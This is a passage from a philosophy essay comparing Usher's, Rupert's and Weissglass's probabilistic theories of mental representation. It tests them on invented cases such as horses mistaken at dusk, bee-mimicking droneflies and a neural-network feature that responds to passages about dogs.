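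Usher's scheme sets no threshold. A probability of 0.25 would fail almost any fixed standard of reliability, but it is more than 200 times the probability of a horse given her only other thought. Usher can therefore claim that his scheme needs no arbitrary criteria.

The two conditions always agree when, as here, there are two candidates and two representations that together cover every case. With more of either, the conditions can disagree, and it then matters how they combine. In a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that Usher never meant the conditions as a joint test. She says he offers an "external scheme", roughly the forward condition, and an "internal scheme", roughly the backward one, and that each is sufficient for its own kind of content. In the other paper, Sebastián and Artiga accept that Usher can be read this way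 but think the joint version probably captures his insights better. Several objections below depend on which reading is right.

Rupert's success rate leaves out the occasions on which a thing goes unnoticed. If Usher's probabilities include them, the two rules can choose different kinds. The man in the earlier example notices only ten of 1,000 passing horses and thinks "horse" at nine of them. Suppose that 1,000 donkeys also pass, and that he notices 100 and thinks "horse" at 20 of those. Horses have the higher success rate (0.9 against 0.2), but donkeys have the higher forward probability (0.02 against 0.009).

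### False alarms

One standard objection to statistical theories is that a vulnerable animal may react as if to a predator many times for each predator that appears. Most occurrences of its "danger" state then have harmless causes, but it would be absurd to conclude that the state represents harmless things.

Here is an invented version, in which the animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass.

| | Predator | Wind | Total |
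|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Danger" | 9 | 198 | 207 |
| "Safe" | 1 | 792 | 793 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The wind causes 198 of the 207 "danger" states, about 96%. But the state meets the forward condition for predators, because a predator produces "danger" with probability 0.9 and the wind does so with probability 0.2. It also meets the backward condition, because the probability of a predator is about 0.043 given "danger" and 0.001 given "safe".

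Usher says that we should condition on the object when choosing between several objects for one mental state, and on the mental state when choosing between several mental states for one object. The derivation shows why. Ranking predators and wind by their backward probabilities leaves out P(S), which differs between them, so the wind ranks first merely because it is common. Ranking representations by their forward probabilities goes wrong in a similar way. If the animal also has a state "something moved", which every rustle produces, that state occurs for ten predators out of ten and "danger" for only nine, so "something moved" would rank first merely because it occurs all the time.

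This also deals with part of Godfrey-Smith's problem about costs and payoffs. In the berry example, the eager and the cautious "food" signals are both more likely to occur for an edible berry than for a poisonous one. Both therefore meet the forward condition for edible berries, although the strength of the poison affects which signal is worth having.

Usher's theory still rules out some frequent errors. The forward condition allows wrong causes to outnumber right ones, but no wrong cause may be more likely than the right one to produce the representation. Artiga and Sebastián argue that mimicry can violate this condition. As the harmless droneflies that mimic bees become more common, looking like a bee protects bees less, and bees could evolve to look less typical. A dronefly might then be more likely than a bee to produce the predator's "bee" state. On Usher's theory the state would no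 longer represent bees, but it is hard to see why the predator would avoid the insect unless the state meant something like "bee".

They also object that Usher makes content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. This objection doesn't apply to the forward condition, because killing bees changes how often the predator is wrong but not the probability that a given bee will produce the state.

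It can be true of the backward condition. Suppose a place has 100 bees, 100 droneflies and 100 wasps, and a predator there has two states. The first occurs for 90 of the bees and 50 of the droneflies, so its backward probability for bees is 90 out of 140, or 0.64. The second occurs for 60 of the bees and 30 of the wasps, so its probability is 60 out of 90, or 0.67, which makes it the better sign of a bee. If half the droneflies die, the first state's probability rises to 0.78 and it becomes the better sign, even though the predator's brain and its reactions to the three insects haven't changed.

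### "Most likely to have caused it"

The abstract of Usher's 2001 paper says that a concept represents the class most likely to have caused it, which sounds like a backward probability. The most likely cause of the farm worker's latest "horse" thought is a cow, with a probability of 0.75, so on this reading the concept would represent cows, whereas the forward condition gives horses.

The conflict disappears if the candidates are equally common, since by Bayes' theorem they then rank in the same order in both directions. With 500 horses and 500 cows and the same reactions to each, the probability of a horse given "horse" would be about 0.94. The conflict also disappears if "likely" is taken in the statistician's sense, in which the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The likelihood of "a horse caused it" is then P(R given horse), which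 is the forward probability.

Usher's wording is loose again in the 2004 comment, where he says that when a cell for some kind fires, one can infer that this kind is most likely present. That would be false for the frightened animal's "danger" cell. But he says explicitly in the same paper that a comparison between objects should condition on the object, and his treatment of false alarms would fail otherwise. It seems best to follow the equations and read the phrase in the abstract as an informal paraphrase of them.

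### Error as noise

Usher argues mainly against teleosemantics, which explains content by biological function. On the version he criticises, a frog's visual cells represent flies because natural selection favoured them for signalling flies. The cells also respond to other small dark moving things, and such a response counts as an error because the system has malfunctioned.

Usher denies that error has to involve malfunction. Brains are noisy, and any system that sorts things by noisy evidence will sometimes misclassify them. He adds that noise can even improve performance, especially when an animal has to respond quickly. This effect is called stochastic resonance. The farm worker's mistakes fit this account well. Her eyes work normally, but it is dusk, and if she were strict enough never to mistake a cow for a horse, she would probably miss more horses.

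Usher also doubts that appeals to function give the right contents. Flies helped the frog's ancestors survive because they are nutritious, so it isn't clear why the cells should represent flies rather than food. If a frog can tell flies from mosquitoes but eats both, its two representations serve the same purpose, and a theory based on function cannot distinguish their contents. Comparing probabilities can, because flies and mosquitoes will produce the two representations at different rates. This works less well for distinguishing flies from dark moving dots in general, because if the frog's cells respond equally to all such dots, flies score no higher than the rest.

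### Present dispositions instead of history

On Usher's theory, content depends mainly on how a creature would sort things now. Its past matters only because it usually explains those dispositions.

Usher's comment responds to SINBAD, Dan Ryder's model of how cells in the cortex learn to respond to properties that occur together. Ryder holds that such a cell represents a kind K because evolution gave these networks the function of making reliable predictions, and the cell serves that function by corresponding to K. Usher replies that, with different random connections at the start, the same cell could have come to respond to another kind, L, and predicted just as well. The general function of prediction therefore can't explain why the cell represents K, and the cell's actual response to K seems to be enough to explain this.

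Usher uses an experiment on monkeys by Freedman and colleagues (2001) as a case in which cells' present responses differ from their past ones. As Usher describes it, the monkeys first learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and some cells in the prefrontal cortex came to respond to cats. The experimenters then changed the task so that different aspects of the pictures mattered, and some of the cells that had responded to cats now responded to animals with long legs. Usher says that these cells now represent long-legged animals, whereas on a historical theory they should probably still represent cats, with which they had the longer connection.

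A defender of historical theories could reply that the most recent training is what counts. Usher anticipates this reply and says it concedes his point, because the only reason to privilege the recent training is that the cell now responds more vigorously to long legs. A better reply is that if learning can give a cell a function, as Dretske thought, then retraining can give it a new one, and a historical theory can explain the change without appealing to the cell's present responses. The experiment counts against theories that give priority to the longest history, but it doesn't refute every historical theory.

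Swampman, a cleaner test, is an imaginary creature that forms by chance out of molecules in a swamp, with a body and brain exactly like a living person's but no past. Millikan and Neander, who defend teleosemantics, accept that he would have no beliefs or desires. On Usher's theory, he means water by "water" as long as he can identify it as well as we can. Rupert's success rate gives the same result as the historical theories, at least if it counts only actual encounters. Nothing has yet caused Swampman to think anything, so the ratio for every kind is 0/0. Rupert stipulates that the rate in such cases is 0, so no kind has the highest rate for any of Swampman's terms.

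Usher takes the same view of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different composition. He thinks its inhabitants mean the same by "water" as we do. A common view is that they don't, because the other liquid has always caused their use of the word. Usher replies that, for all anyone knows, water in Europe and America might differ in some elementary particle that doesn't affect its properties. A historical theorist would then have to deny that Europeans and Americans share the concept. Usher takes "water" to be a blended representation that covers both water and the Twin Earth liquid, much as someone who can't tell beeches from elms may have one representation for both trees.

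His own conditions may not allow this. If the two liquids are equally likely to produce "water", neither has the higher forward probability, and strictly speaking "water" represents neither of them. He says the blend includes whatever can cause a person to think "water" more than it causes other thoughts. Taken literally, this compares representations by their forward probabilities, which he warns against when discussing false alarms.

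Millikan also objected that relying on dispositions is impractical, because nobody can count all the merely possible situations in which a thing might or might not produce a representation. Usher replies that neuroscientists already use mutual information to work out what neurons represent, and that only the order of the candidates matters, so a full count is unnecessary. In practice one uses a "neutral context" and assumes that the situations favouring one candidate balance those favouring another.

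This works when one candidate leads by a wide margin, but in closer cases the choice of context can decide the result. Two fabrics might produce the same colour state, one with probability 0.9 under lamps and 0.3 in daylight, the other with 0.6 and 0.5. If half the viewing is under lamps, the first fabric has the higher overall probability, 0.60 to 0.55. If only 30% is under lamps, the second does, 0.53 to 0.48. Even an equal split needs a justification. A researcher who measures a network feature faces the same decision when she chooses which texts to test it on.

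### Broader and narrower representations

The backward condition is useful when a broad representation responds especially well to one of its instances. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a group of neurons, MAMMAL, that responds to all mammals but most reliably to dogs. The forward condition alone would make it represent dogs. The backward condition prevents this, because a dog is more likely to be present when the DOG neurons are active than when MAMMAL is. On the joint reading, however, MAMMAL then represents nothing. It fails the backward condition for dogs, and it fails the forward condition for mammals because dogs are more likely to activate it than mammals as a whole.

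The same condition causes trouble with representations that are narrower than the candidate. Adding two more invented features to the example of F shows this, though the test is not Usher's own. A pet feature is active in 2,000 passages, of which 950 are about dogs. A poodle feature is active only in the 50 passages about poodles.

| Feature | Active passages | Of these, about dogs | P(about dogs given feature active) |
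|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pet feature | 2,000 | 950 | 0.475 |
| F | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Poodle feature | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

F scores higher than the pet feature, as it should, but lower than the poodle feature. On the joint reading, F therefore cannot represent the class of passages about dogs, even though it is active in 900 of them and the poodle feature in only 50. Shannon's average measure would lower the poodle feature's score for the 950 passages it misses. The same thing can happen with people. If someone occasionally mistakes a fox for a dog, but only ever mistakes other dogs for poodles, her "poodle" concept is a surer sign of a dog than her "dog" concept.

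Usher does restrict the candidates. Ryder, also commenting on Sebastián and Artiga, quotes him as excluding events such as "a glimpse of a dog in the dark", on the ground that only objects are represented, not objects in a particular situation. Like Rupert's natural kinds, this restriction should exclude candidates such as "cow on a dark night". Ryder thinks it is ad hoc, because it limits the candidates to categories that people find intuitive without explaining why we represent those. It also doesn't help with F, because poodles and dogs are both ordinary classes of objects. Usher is willing to let a cell represent animals with long legs, which suggests that he allows quite specific classes.

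Requiring all candidates to be at the same level of generality, such as dogs, cats and horses, would make things worse. With poodles no longer a candidate, dogs would have the highest forward probability for the poodle feature (50 out of 1,000, against none for cats or horses). The poodle feature would then meet both conditions for dogs, and F would still fail. To avoid this, the rule would also have to limit the representations to one level, but we can't tell which level a representation belongs to until we know what it represents.

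A more promising repair would count two representations as rivals for a candidate only if that candidate has the highest forward probability for both. The poodle feature would then no longer count as a rival for dogs, because poodles have the highest forward probability for it. But F would be excluded too, because passages about poodles activate it more reliably than passages about dogs in general do (0.98 against 0.90).

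Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a related theory on which a representation's content is the item in the environment that it shares the most mutual information with. He limits the candidates to items that could help explain some capacity of the system, such as recognising faces. Like Usher, he doesn't rely on evolutionary history, because he understands a part's function as what it contributes to the system now. His rule compares items for a single representation, so a narrower representation can't disqualify a broader one.

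On Cao's reading, Usher can avoid the problem in a similar way. If the forward and backward conditions define separate kinds of content, the poodle feature may be the best sign of dogs without affecting what F represents in the external sense. But then the backward condition can no longer rule out MAMMAL representing dogs in that sense.

### Two representations of the same thing

The backward condition also implies that no two representations can stand for the same thing, because only one of them can have the highest backward probability. Artiga and Sebastián object that brains often seem to represent one thing twice. They cite the intersensory redundancy hypothesis, according to which infants follow a moving object better when sight and hearing provide matching information about its path, for instance as it passes behind a screen.

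Suppose one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both represent the path. On Usher's theory, if the path is even slightly more probable given one network's activity than given the other's, the network with the lower probability does not represent it. If the two probabilities are exactly equal, neither network does. Experiments should decide whether both networks represent the path, and a definition of representation shouldn't rule it out in advance.

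One reply is to allow ties by replacing "higher than" with "at least as high as" in both conditions. Equally reliable networks could then represent the same path, and "water" could refer to both liquids that produce it equally often. Artiga and Sebastián answer that many real duplicates will differ somewhat in reliability, since there is no reason for vision and hearing to be equally good at tracking a path. A tie also doesn't guarantee that both candidates belong in the extension, because it may result from a regular mistake, as with the bees and droneflies.

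Usher could allow near-ties, as Rupert does, but he would then have to say how near is near enough, which brings back the kind of arbitrary cut-off his theory was supposed to avoid. Statistical significance can't set the cut-off, because with enough observations even a tiny difference in reliability becomes significant. On Cao's reading, Usher doesn't need a cut-off for the two networks, since both can meet the forward condition for the path. He would still need one for "water" if the two liquids produced it at almost the same rate.

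## Which candidate wins under each rule

Rupert ranks natural kinds by their success rates, and Usher's forward condition ranks classes of objects by how likely each is to produce the representation. Artiga and Sebastián are nearly right that Rupert's theory is the forward condition with natural kinds as the only candidates, but a short calculation shows where the two differ.

### When the two forward rankings agree

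Whenever a candidate produces a particular representation, it produces some representation or other. The forward probability is therefore a product:

P(R given S) = (success rate of S for R) × P(some representation given S)

This holds exactly if both theorists count over the same occasions. The last factor, the noticing rate, is how often a thing of kind S has any effect on the subject's thoughts. If all the candidates have the same noticing rate, it multiplies every success rate by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Rupert and Usher must then choose the same winner from any set of candidates.

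The rules can give different winners only when the candidates' noticing rates differ. In the earlier example of horses and donkeys passing a man, horses had a success rate of 0.9 for "horse", 4.5 times the donkeys' rate of 0.2. But he noticed donkeys ten times as often as horses, which more than offset their lower success rate, so donkeys had the higher forward probability.

Rupert's denominator seems better than Usher's in cases like this one. Suppose that 1,000 moles live under the fields a man crosses. He sees five of them, and each makes him think "mole". He also sees 200 rats and mistakes two of them for moles. If every mole underground counts as present, Usher's forward probability of "mole" is 0.005 for moles and 0.01 for rats, so the man's "mole" refers to rats. Rupert's success rates are 1 for moles and 0.01 for rats, so it refers to moles. Usher could reply that a mole underground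 isn't present in the relevant sense, but he would then have to say what presence requires. Rupert doesn't need to define presence, because he counts only the animals that caused a thought.

For the feature F, the noticing rate is 1 for every candidate as long as each passage activates at least one feature. The two rankings of the seven candidates are then identical.

### What still separates the theories

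| | Rupert | Usher |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Natural kinds | Classes of objects that can cause the representation |
| Occasions that count | Encounters that have happened | How the creature would respond now |
| Denominator | Occasions when the candidate caused some representation | Occasions when the candidate was present |
| Comparison between representations | None | Backward condition |
| Near ties | All the leading kinds belong to the extension | Only the highest candidate does |

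Training changes what a network's features respond to, so the difference between past encounters and present responses could matter a good deal. Suppose that early in training a feature is active in 90% of passages about cats and 10% of passages about dogs, and that the two rates swap after 10,000 passages of each. From then on, dogs have the higher forward probability on Usher's theory. Success rates change more slowly because they include the whole history. After 2,000 more passages of each, the rate is still 0.77 for cats (9,200 out of 12,000) and 0.23 for dogs. The two rates become equal only after another 8,000 of each.

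Rupert's formula doesn't require us to restart the count when training ends, though we could. He leaves open whether possible encounters should sometimes count, and counting them could bring his result closer to Usher's.

Counting past encounters has the advantage of always giving a definite success rate, whereas Usher's probabilities depend on a range of situations that somebody has to specify. Roche and Sober point out that a probabilistic theory of content requires only that the relevant probabilities exist, not that anyone has sample data. This is a fair reply to a complaint about missing data, but it doesn't determine which situations the probabilities cover.

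Rupert's theory has no counterpart to the backward condition, so two terms can share an extension, and a narrower representation can't disqualify a broader one the way the poodle feature disqualified F on the joint reading of Usher. But without this condition, the MAMMAL neurons would refer to dogs if dogs were their most efficient cause.

Rupert's rule for near ties also gives a different result for F than Usher's strict comparison, under which "my dog" wins alone. The four highest success rates are 1.00, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. If we ignore for now whether any of the seven candidates is a natural kind, and if these rates are roughly equal, all four candidates belong to the extension. F would then refer to passages that contain the word "dog" or are about dogs, since these include the passages that contain "my dog" and those about poodles.

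Rupert gives two instructions that can conflict here. He says the winning kind should lead by a statistically significant margin, and also that kinds with roughly equal rates share the extension. "My dog" leads "dog" by a small but highly significant margin. F is inactive in 50 of the 1,000 passages containing "dog", and none of these is among the 200 containing "my dog". The odds against that happening by chance are about 100,000 to 1. Rupert doesn't say which instruction has priority.

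### Seven candidates and five measures

The forward ranking is one of several that we can make from the same counts. Recall and precision are the forward and backward probabilities. Researchers who want a single number often use F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The class of all passages has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.01. The ordinary average of these is about 0.5, but the F1 is 0.02.

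Pointwise mutual information considers only passages where F is active and the candidate is present. Shannon's average mutual information adds the other three cases: F active without the candidate, the candidate without F, and neither. It sums the logarithms for all four cases, weighting each by how often the case occurs. The total measures how much we learn about one variable, on average, by finding out the other. No candidate can score more than about 0.081 bits here, because that is the total uncertainty about whether F is active.

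| Candidate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Pointwise (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Containing "my dog" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 6.64 | 0.014 |
| About poodles | 0.98 | 0.049 | 0.09 | 6.61 | 0.003 |
| Containing the word "dog" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 6.57 | 0.072 |
| About dogs | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 6.49 | 0.065 |
| Occasioned by actual dogs | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 6.13 | 0.033 |
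| About mammals | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 4.17 | 0.035 |
| All passages | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

"My dog" has the highest recall, 1, although it accounts for only a fifth of F's activations. Narrow candidates tend to have higher recall because they have fewer members that might fail to activate F. A class containing only a single passage in which F is active would also have a recall of 1. Pointwise mutual information ranks the candidates in the same order, since it is the logarithm of the ratio of recall to F's overall frequency, 0.01.

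Precision favours broad candidates. Widening a class can't reduce the number of activations it covers, so the class of all passages wins with a perfect score, even though we learn nothing about F from it. Passages about mammals tie with passages about dogs at 0.90, because the 4,000 passages about other mammals in which F is inactive don't affect precision.

F1 and average mutual information penalise both faults, and both rank the word "dog" first. For "dog", the 950 passages in which word and feature occur together contribute 0.062 bits to the average, and the 98,950 with neither contribute 0.014. Each of the two kinds of mismatch subtracts 0.002, for a total of 0.072 bits. "My dog" has a slightly higher pointwise score, but it occurs with the feature in only 200 passages, which contribute 0.013 bits.

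The choice between the pointwise and average versions therefore changes what F represents. Usher calls his measure Shannon mutual information, but the comparisons he derives from it use the pointwise version. "My dog" wins on that version, but F fails the backward condition if the model has another feature that is active only on the phrase "my dog". That feature's backward probability for the phrase is 1, compared with 0.20 for F. In that case, F represents nothing on the joint reading of Usher's conditions.

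F1 and average mutual information can rank candidates differently. Passages occasioned by actual dogs have twice the F1 of passages about mammals, but slightly lower average mutual information. F1 counts all mismatches equally, and the mammal candidate has 4,200 of them against 680 for actual dogs. Average mutual information measures how much knowing whether a passage fits the candidate reduces uncertainty about whether F is active. The mammal candidate scores higher because F is active in only 100 of the 95,000 passages that aren't about mammals, compared with 440 of the 99,200 that weren't occasioned by actual dogs.

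Average mutual information is also just as high for passages that don't contain the word "dog" as for passages that do, since knowing whether a passage belongs to one group tells you whether it belongs to the other. A theory that used it to settle reference would need an extra clause requiring the candidate to make the representation more likely. F1 doesn't have this problem, because a candidate has low precision and low recall if F tends to be active only when the candidate is absent.

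The candidates must be restricted whichever of these measures is used. The class that consists of exactly the 1,000 passages in which F is active has recall, precision and F1 of 1, and its average mutual information is 0.081 bits, the maximum. If this class is allowed as a candidate, no other candidate can score higher on any of the measures, and no activation of F can count as an error. F1 and average mutual information correct the bias towards narrow or broad classes, but they do not solve the disjunction problem.

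### Weissglass's greatest reduction in surprise

A more recent theory makes the choice of candidates just as important. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes that the content of a signal is the event whose surprisal the signal reduces most. The surprisal of an event is −log₂ P(event), so an event with a probability of 1 has none, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The reduction for a candidate is

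log₂ P(S given R) − log₂ P(S)

This is the logarithm of the ratio of P(S given R) to P(S), which is again the pointwise mutual information. If each candidate's probability before the signal is its share of the whole collection, Weissglass's rule ranks the seven candidates in the same order as recall does.

| Candidate | Probability before | Probability when F is active | Multiplied by | Increase |
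|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Containing "my dog" | 0.002 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.198 |
| About poodles | 0.0005 | 0.049 | 98 | 0.049 |
| Containing the word "dog" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.94 |
| About dogs | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.89 |
| Occasioned by actual dogs | 0.008 | 0.56 | 70 | 0.552 |
| About mammals | 0.05 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.85 |
| All passages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The winner is "my dog", whose probability rises a hundredfold when F is active. But the phrase is still absent four times out of five when F is active. Someone using F to tell what a passage contains would do much better to infer the word "dog".

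Weissglass presents the rule as a solution to both misrepresentation and the disjunction problem. The rule allows for misrepresentation. The farm worker's thought "horse" makes a horse 12.5 times as probable and a cow less probable, so it refers to horses even though three quarters of its tokenings are mistakes. The rule also excludes "horse or cow", because every animal in the field is one or the other, so the probability of that disjunction was already 1 and the thought cannot raise it.

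But the rule doesn't exclude every disjunction. The class of horses together with the 57 cows that looked to her like horses contains 77 of the 1,000 animals, so its probability before the thought is 0.077. Afterwards it is 1, because these animals caused all 76 of her "horse" thoughts. This is a 13-fold rise, compared with 12.5-fold for horses alone. Weissglass acknowledges one difficult remaining challenge, the partition problem, which is how to divide the world into the events that compete. The solution to the disjunction problem depends on the answer, because it decides whether this class is one of those events.

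The way one measures the rise in probability matters too. Roche and Sober describe a family of theories on which a belief has the content that it confirms most, meaning the content whose probability it raises most. Measuring the rise as a ratio gives Weissglass's rule. If we measure it as a difference, as in the last column of the table, the word "dog" wins with a rise of 0.94, and "my dog" drops to fifth place. In this example the differences put all seven candidates in the same order as average mutual information. Whether F represents a word or a two-word phrase therefore depends on the measure, and I can see no reason in the idea of confirmation itself to prefer one measure over another.

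### Bees, droneflies and changes in numbers

Recall doesn't depend on how common a candidate is, an advantage that these examples don't show. We can test this with Artiga and Sebastián's case of droneflies that mimic bees. Suppose a predator has a state that makes it avoid bees, and that bees and droneflies each trigger the state with probability 0.6. Of every 100 insects it meets, 40 are bees and 60 are droneflies.

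| | Bees | Droneflies | Bees or droneflies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insects met | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Insects that trigger the state | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Forward probability | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Backward probability | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Intuitively, the state represents bees and the predator is wrong more often than it is right, but none of the measures gives that result. The forward probabilities are equal, so the state represents neither insect under Usher's strict comparison and both under Rupert's rule for ties. Precision and F1 favour droneflies over bees. If the disjunction "bee or dronefly" is allowed as a candidate, it beats both, so the measure that did well on the dog feature implies that the predator is never wrong.

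Mutual information does not help if bees and droneflies are the only insects. The state is equally likely for either, so it carries no information about which one is there. Adding 900 beetles that never trigger the state makes it informative, but the state then raises the probability of bees, of droneflies and of the disjunction by the same factor of ten, so their pointwise scores remain tied. The disjunction wins again on average score, with 0.23 bits against 0.11 for droneflies and 0.07 for bees.

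Artiga and Sebastián also object that a theory like Usher's makes content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. Suppose 20 of the 40 bees die at random. Twelve of the remaining 20 trigger the state, as do 36 of the 60 droneflies. The backward probability of a bee falls from 0.40 to 0.25, but both forward probabilities are still 0.60. On this test, the objection fails against the forward condition, which is the only condition in Rupert's theory.

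Their reason for it concerns states that are wrong more often than right. If such a state also meets the forward condition, the wrong cause must be more common than the right one. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, which seems to be a slip.) The point is correct, but it is about how often a state is wrong, not what it represents. Suppose bees trigger the state with probability 0.65 and droneflies with probability 0.60. Among 40 bees and 60 droneflies, 26 bees and 36 droneflies trigger it, so most of its occurrences are errors. If 20 droneflies die, 26 bees and 24 droneflies trigger it, so most of its occurrences are correct. The state meets the forward condition for bees both before and after the droneflies die.

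Killing insects could still affect the forward comparison if the killing were selective. Suppose 20 of the 40 bees look typical and trigger the state with probability 0.9, while the other 20 trigger it with probability 0.3. The average is 0.6. If ten typical bees die, it falls to 0.5, and droneflies take the lead at 0.6. A forward probability depends on the mix of members in a kind, though not on how many there are. Likewise, the dog feature's recall for passages about dogs would fall if the collection contained fewer pet diaries and more veterinary papers.

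A change in numbers can also alter the forward probabilities themselves, though more slowly, by leading the predator to learn new responses or the insects to evolve a new appearance. It seems reasonable for content to change when the predator's own responses do, but less reasonable when the bees' appearance has changed and the predator hasn't.

Usher's backward condition is more vulnerable to the objection. In the earlier wasp example, the death of some droneflies can determine which of two states is the better sign of a bee, even though nothing in the predator has changed. F1 and average mutual information are vulnerable too. In the original case, if half of the 60 droneflies die, the F1 for bees rises from 0.48 to 0.59 and the F1 for droneflies falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so bees overtake droneflies. These measures depend on everything that triggers a state, which avoids the bias towards narrow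 classes but also makes them change with the population.

One reply to the mimicry case is to accept that the predator's state represents droneflies if they trigger it more reliably than bees do. Rupert comes close to accepting a similarly unexpected result for the female that responds most efficiently to males of another species. Artiga and Sebastián object that the predator would then have no reason to avoid harmless food. I find this convincing for an animal whose state leads directly to avoidance, but less so against Rupert's own theory, which he offers for human terms that have no fixed effect on behaviour.

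Another reply is that the predator represents only the look that the two insects share. Artiga and Sebastián allow that this might be plausible for a simple animal. But people can think about bees, not just things that look like bees, even if most of the insects that prompt the thought are droneflies.

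## Why a nearer cause scores at least as high as a distant one

The look that bees and droneflies share is one step closer to the predator's state than the insects are, which gives it an advantage under Rupert's and Usher's forward rules. Whenever a distant cause affects a representation only through nearer causes, at least one of those nearer causes has a forward probability at least as high.

### The forward probability of a distant cause is an average

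Suppose a dog can make someone think "dog" only through her retina, which has three possible states. The numbers are invented.

| Retinal state | How often a dog produces it | How often it produces "dog" | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
| Partial | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| Obscured | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The forward probability for dogs is the sum of the products, 0.755. For the clear retinal state it is 0.95, so if we assign reference by comparing forward probabilities, "dog" refers to that state rather than to dogs.

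To see that this is no accident of the numbers, write x for the input state, of which exactly one occurs each time. The rules of probability give

P(R given S) = the sum, over every x, of P(x given S) × P(R given x and S)

If S affects R only through x, then once x has occurred it makes no difference whether S produced it. A fox that causes the clear state is as likely as a dog to cause the thought "dog". In the language of probability, x screens off S from R, and P(R given x and S) equals P(R given x). Therefore

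P(R given S) = the sum, over every x, of P(x given S) × P(R given x)

The weights P(x given S) add up to 1, so the forward probability of S, the distant cause, is a weighted average of the forward probabilities of the input states. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it. S ties with the best input state only if every input state it ever produces is equally likely to produce R.

Pointwise mutual information ranks candidates in the same order as forward probability, so the result holds for both Usher's measure and Weissglass's. It also holds for Rupert's success rate if x screens off S from all of the person's terms, because we can then take the same average over the occasions on which at least one of those terms occurs.

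### The data-processing inequality

Average mutual information obeys a similar rule. Write I(R; S) for the average mutual information between R and S. We can split what x and S together tell us about R in two ways:

I(R; x and S) = I(R; x) + I(R; S given x)

I(R; x and S) = I(R; S) + I(R; x given S)

The term I(R; S given x) is what S adds for someone who already knows x. It is zero, because x screens off S. The term I(R; x given S) can't be negative, since an extra fact never reduces information on average. It follows that

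I(R; S) ≤ I(R; x)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Each step in a chain can lose information about the earlier steps but can't create any.

The variable x covers all the possible retinal states, so the inequality doesn't imply that the clear state by itself shares more average information with "dog" than dogs do. But with forward probability, some single input state always scores at least as high as the distant cause. This difference matters when many input states lead to one representation.

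### Faces, and red things that move

Artiga and Sebastián raise the problem for a network of neurons in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Suppose that the network fires strongly when there is a face, and that a face is the most likely thing to be present when it fires. This seems to be good evidence that the network represents faces. But some neurons in the thalamus, at an earlier stage of vision, are also active whenever there is a face. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the network will normally depend more strongly on these neurons than on faces, so a theory like Usher's implies that the network represents activity in the thalamus.

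Even if some principle excluded brain states, "face-looking thing" would remain a candidate. People recognise faces by detecting things that look like faces, and they detect those by detecting simpler features. The same argument applies to the simpler features, and so on down to the last cause before the network fires. Artiga and Sebastián call this the wrong distality attribution problem, because the theory gives a definite content but places it at the wrong distance along the causal chain.

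Their other argument concerns metarepresentations, which are representations of representations, such as the thought that one is seeing red. When a red object moves towards someone, one pathway in her visual system produces a colour state and another produces a motion state. Later processing combines the two, and we would naturally say that the combined state represents a moving red object. If it represents the two earlier states instead, an ordinary perception is a metarepresentation.

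In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga claim that the combined colour and motion state is at least as likely given the motion state alone as given a moving red object. We can test this with an invented example in which a person sees 1,000 moving objects, 100 of them red. The motion state occurs for 950 of the 1,000. The combined state occurs for 90 of the red objects and, by mistake, for 10 of the others, so its probability given a moving red object is 0.9.

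| Candidate | Occurrences | Followed by the combined state | Forward probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moving red object | 100 | 81 | 0.81 |
| Motion state | 950 | 90 | 0.09 |
| Colour and motion states together | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

The claim about the motion state is false here, because that state also occurs with all moving things that aren't red. Sebastián and Artiga reason that the combined state rarely occurs when a moving red object is present and the motion state is absent, but sometimes occurs when the motion state is present and no such object is. This is true and explains why 90 is more than 81. But a forward probability also depends on how often each candidate occurs, and the motion state occurs far more often than moving red objects do.

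The fair comparison is between the object and the colour and motion states together, which Sebastián and Artiga make in the later version of their paper. The two states together score 0.90, and the object scores 0.81. Sebastián and Artiga support this result with the data-processing inequality, which isn't quite enough, because a candidate can have more average information but a lower forward probability, as the word "dog" does for F compared with "my dog". The averaging argument supplies the missing step. In the thalamus example, the rival to faces has to be the particular pattern of activity that faces produce, because neurons that respond to every face, but also to every cup and tree, would have a low forward probability.

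Sebastián and Artiga answer the possible objection that a pair of states is an artificial candidate by saying that "moving red object" is a conjunction too. The pair also gets the highest possible score on Usher's backward condition. The combined state never occurs without the pair, so P(pair given combined state) is 1.

They regard this as worse than the usual distality problem. If a theory implies that a frog's state represents light reaching its eye rather than a fly, a defender can accept the result and still explain why the frog snaps. Such a result is much harder to accept when it involves metarepresentations, because a creature that sees red and one that thinks about its own seeing can do very different things.

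### Many nearer causes for one representation

Cao, commenting on Sebastián and Artiga, objects that the visual system doesn't work as their argument requires. People see a ball as red in both sunlight and lamplight, although very different light reaches the eye. Many early states therefore lead to the same later representation, and each early state may correlate with that representation less well than the ball does.

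This holds for backward probability but not for forward probability. Suppose the 100 joint occurrences of colour and motion states in the table divide among three kinds of lighting, each with a different colour state.

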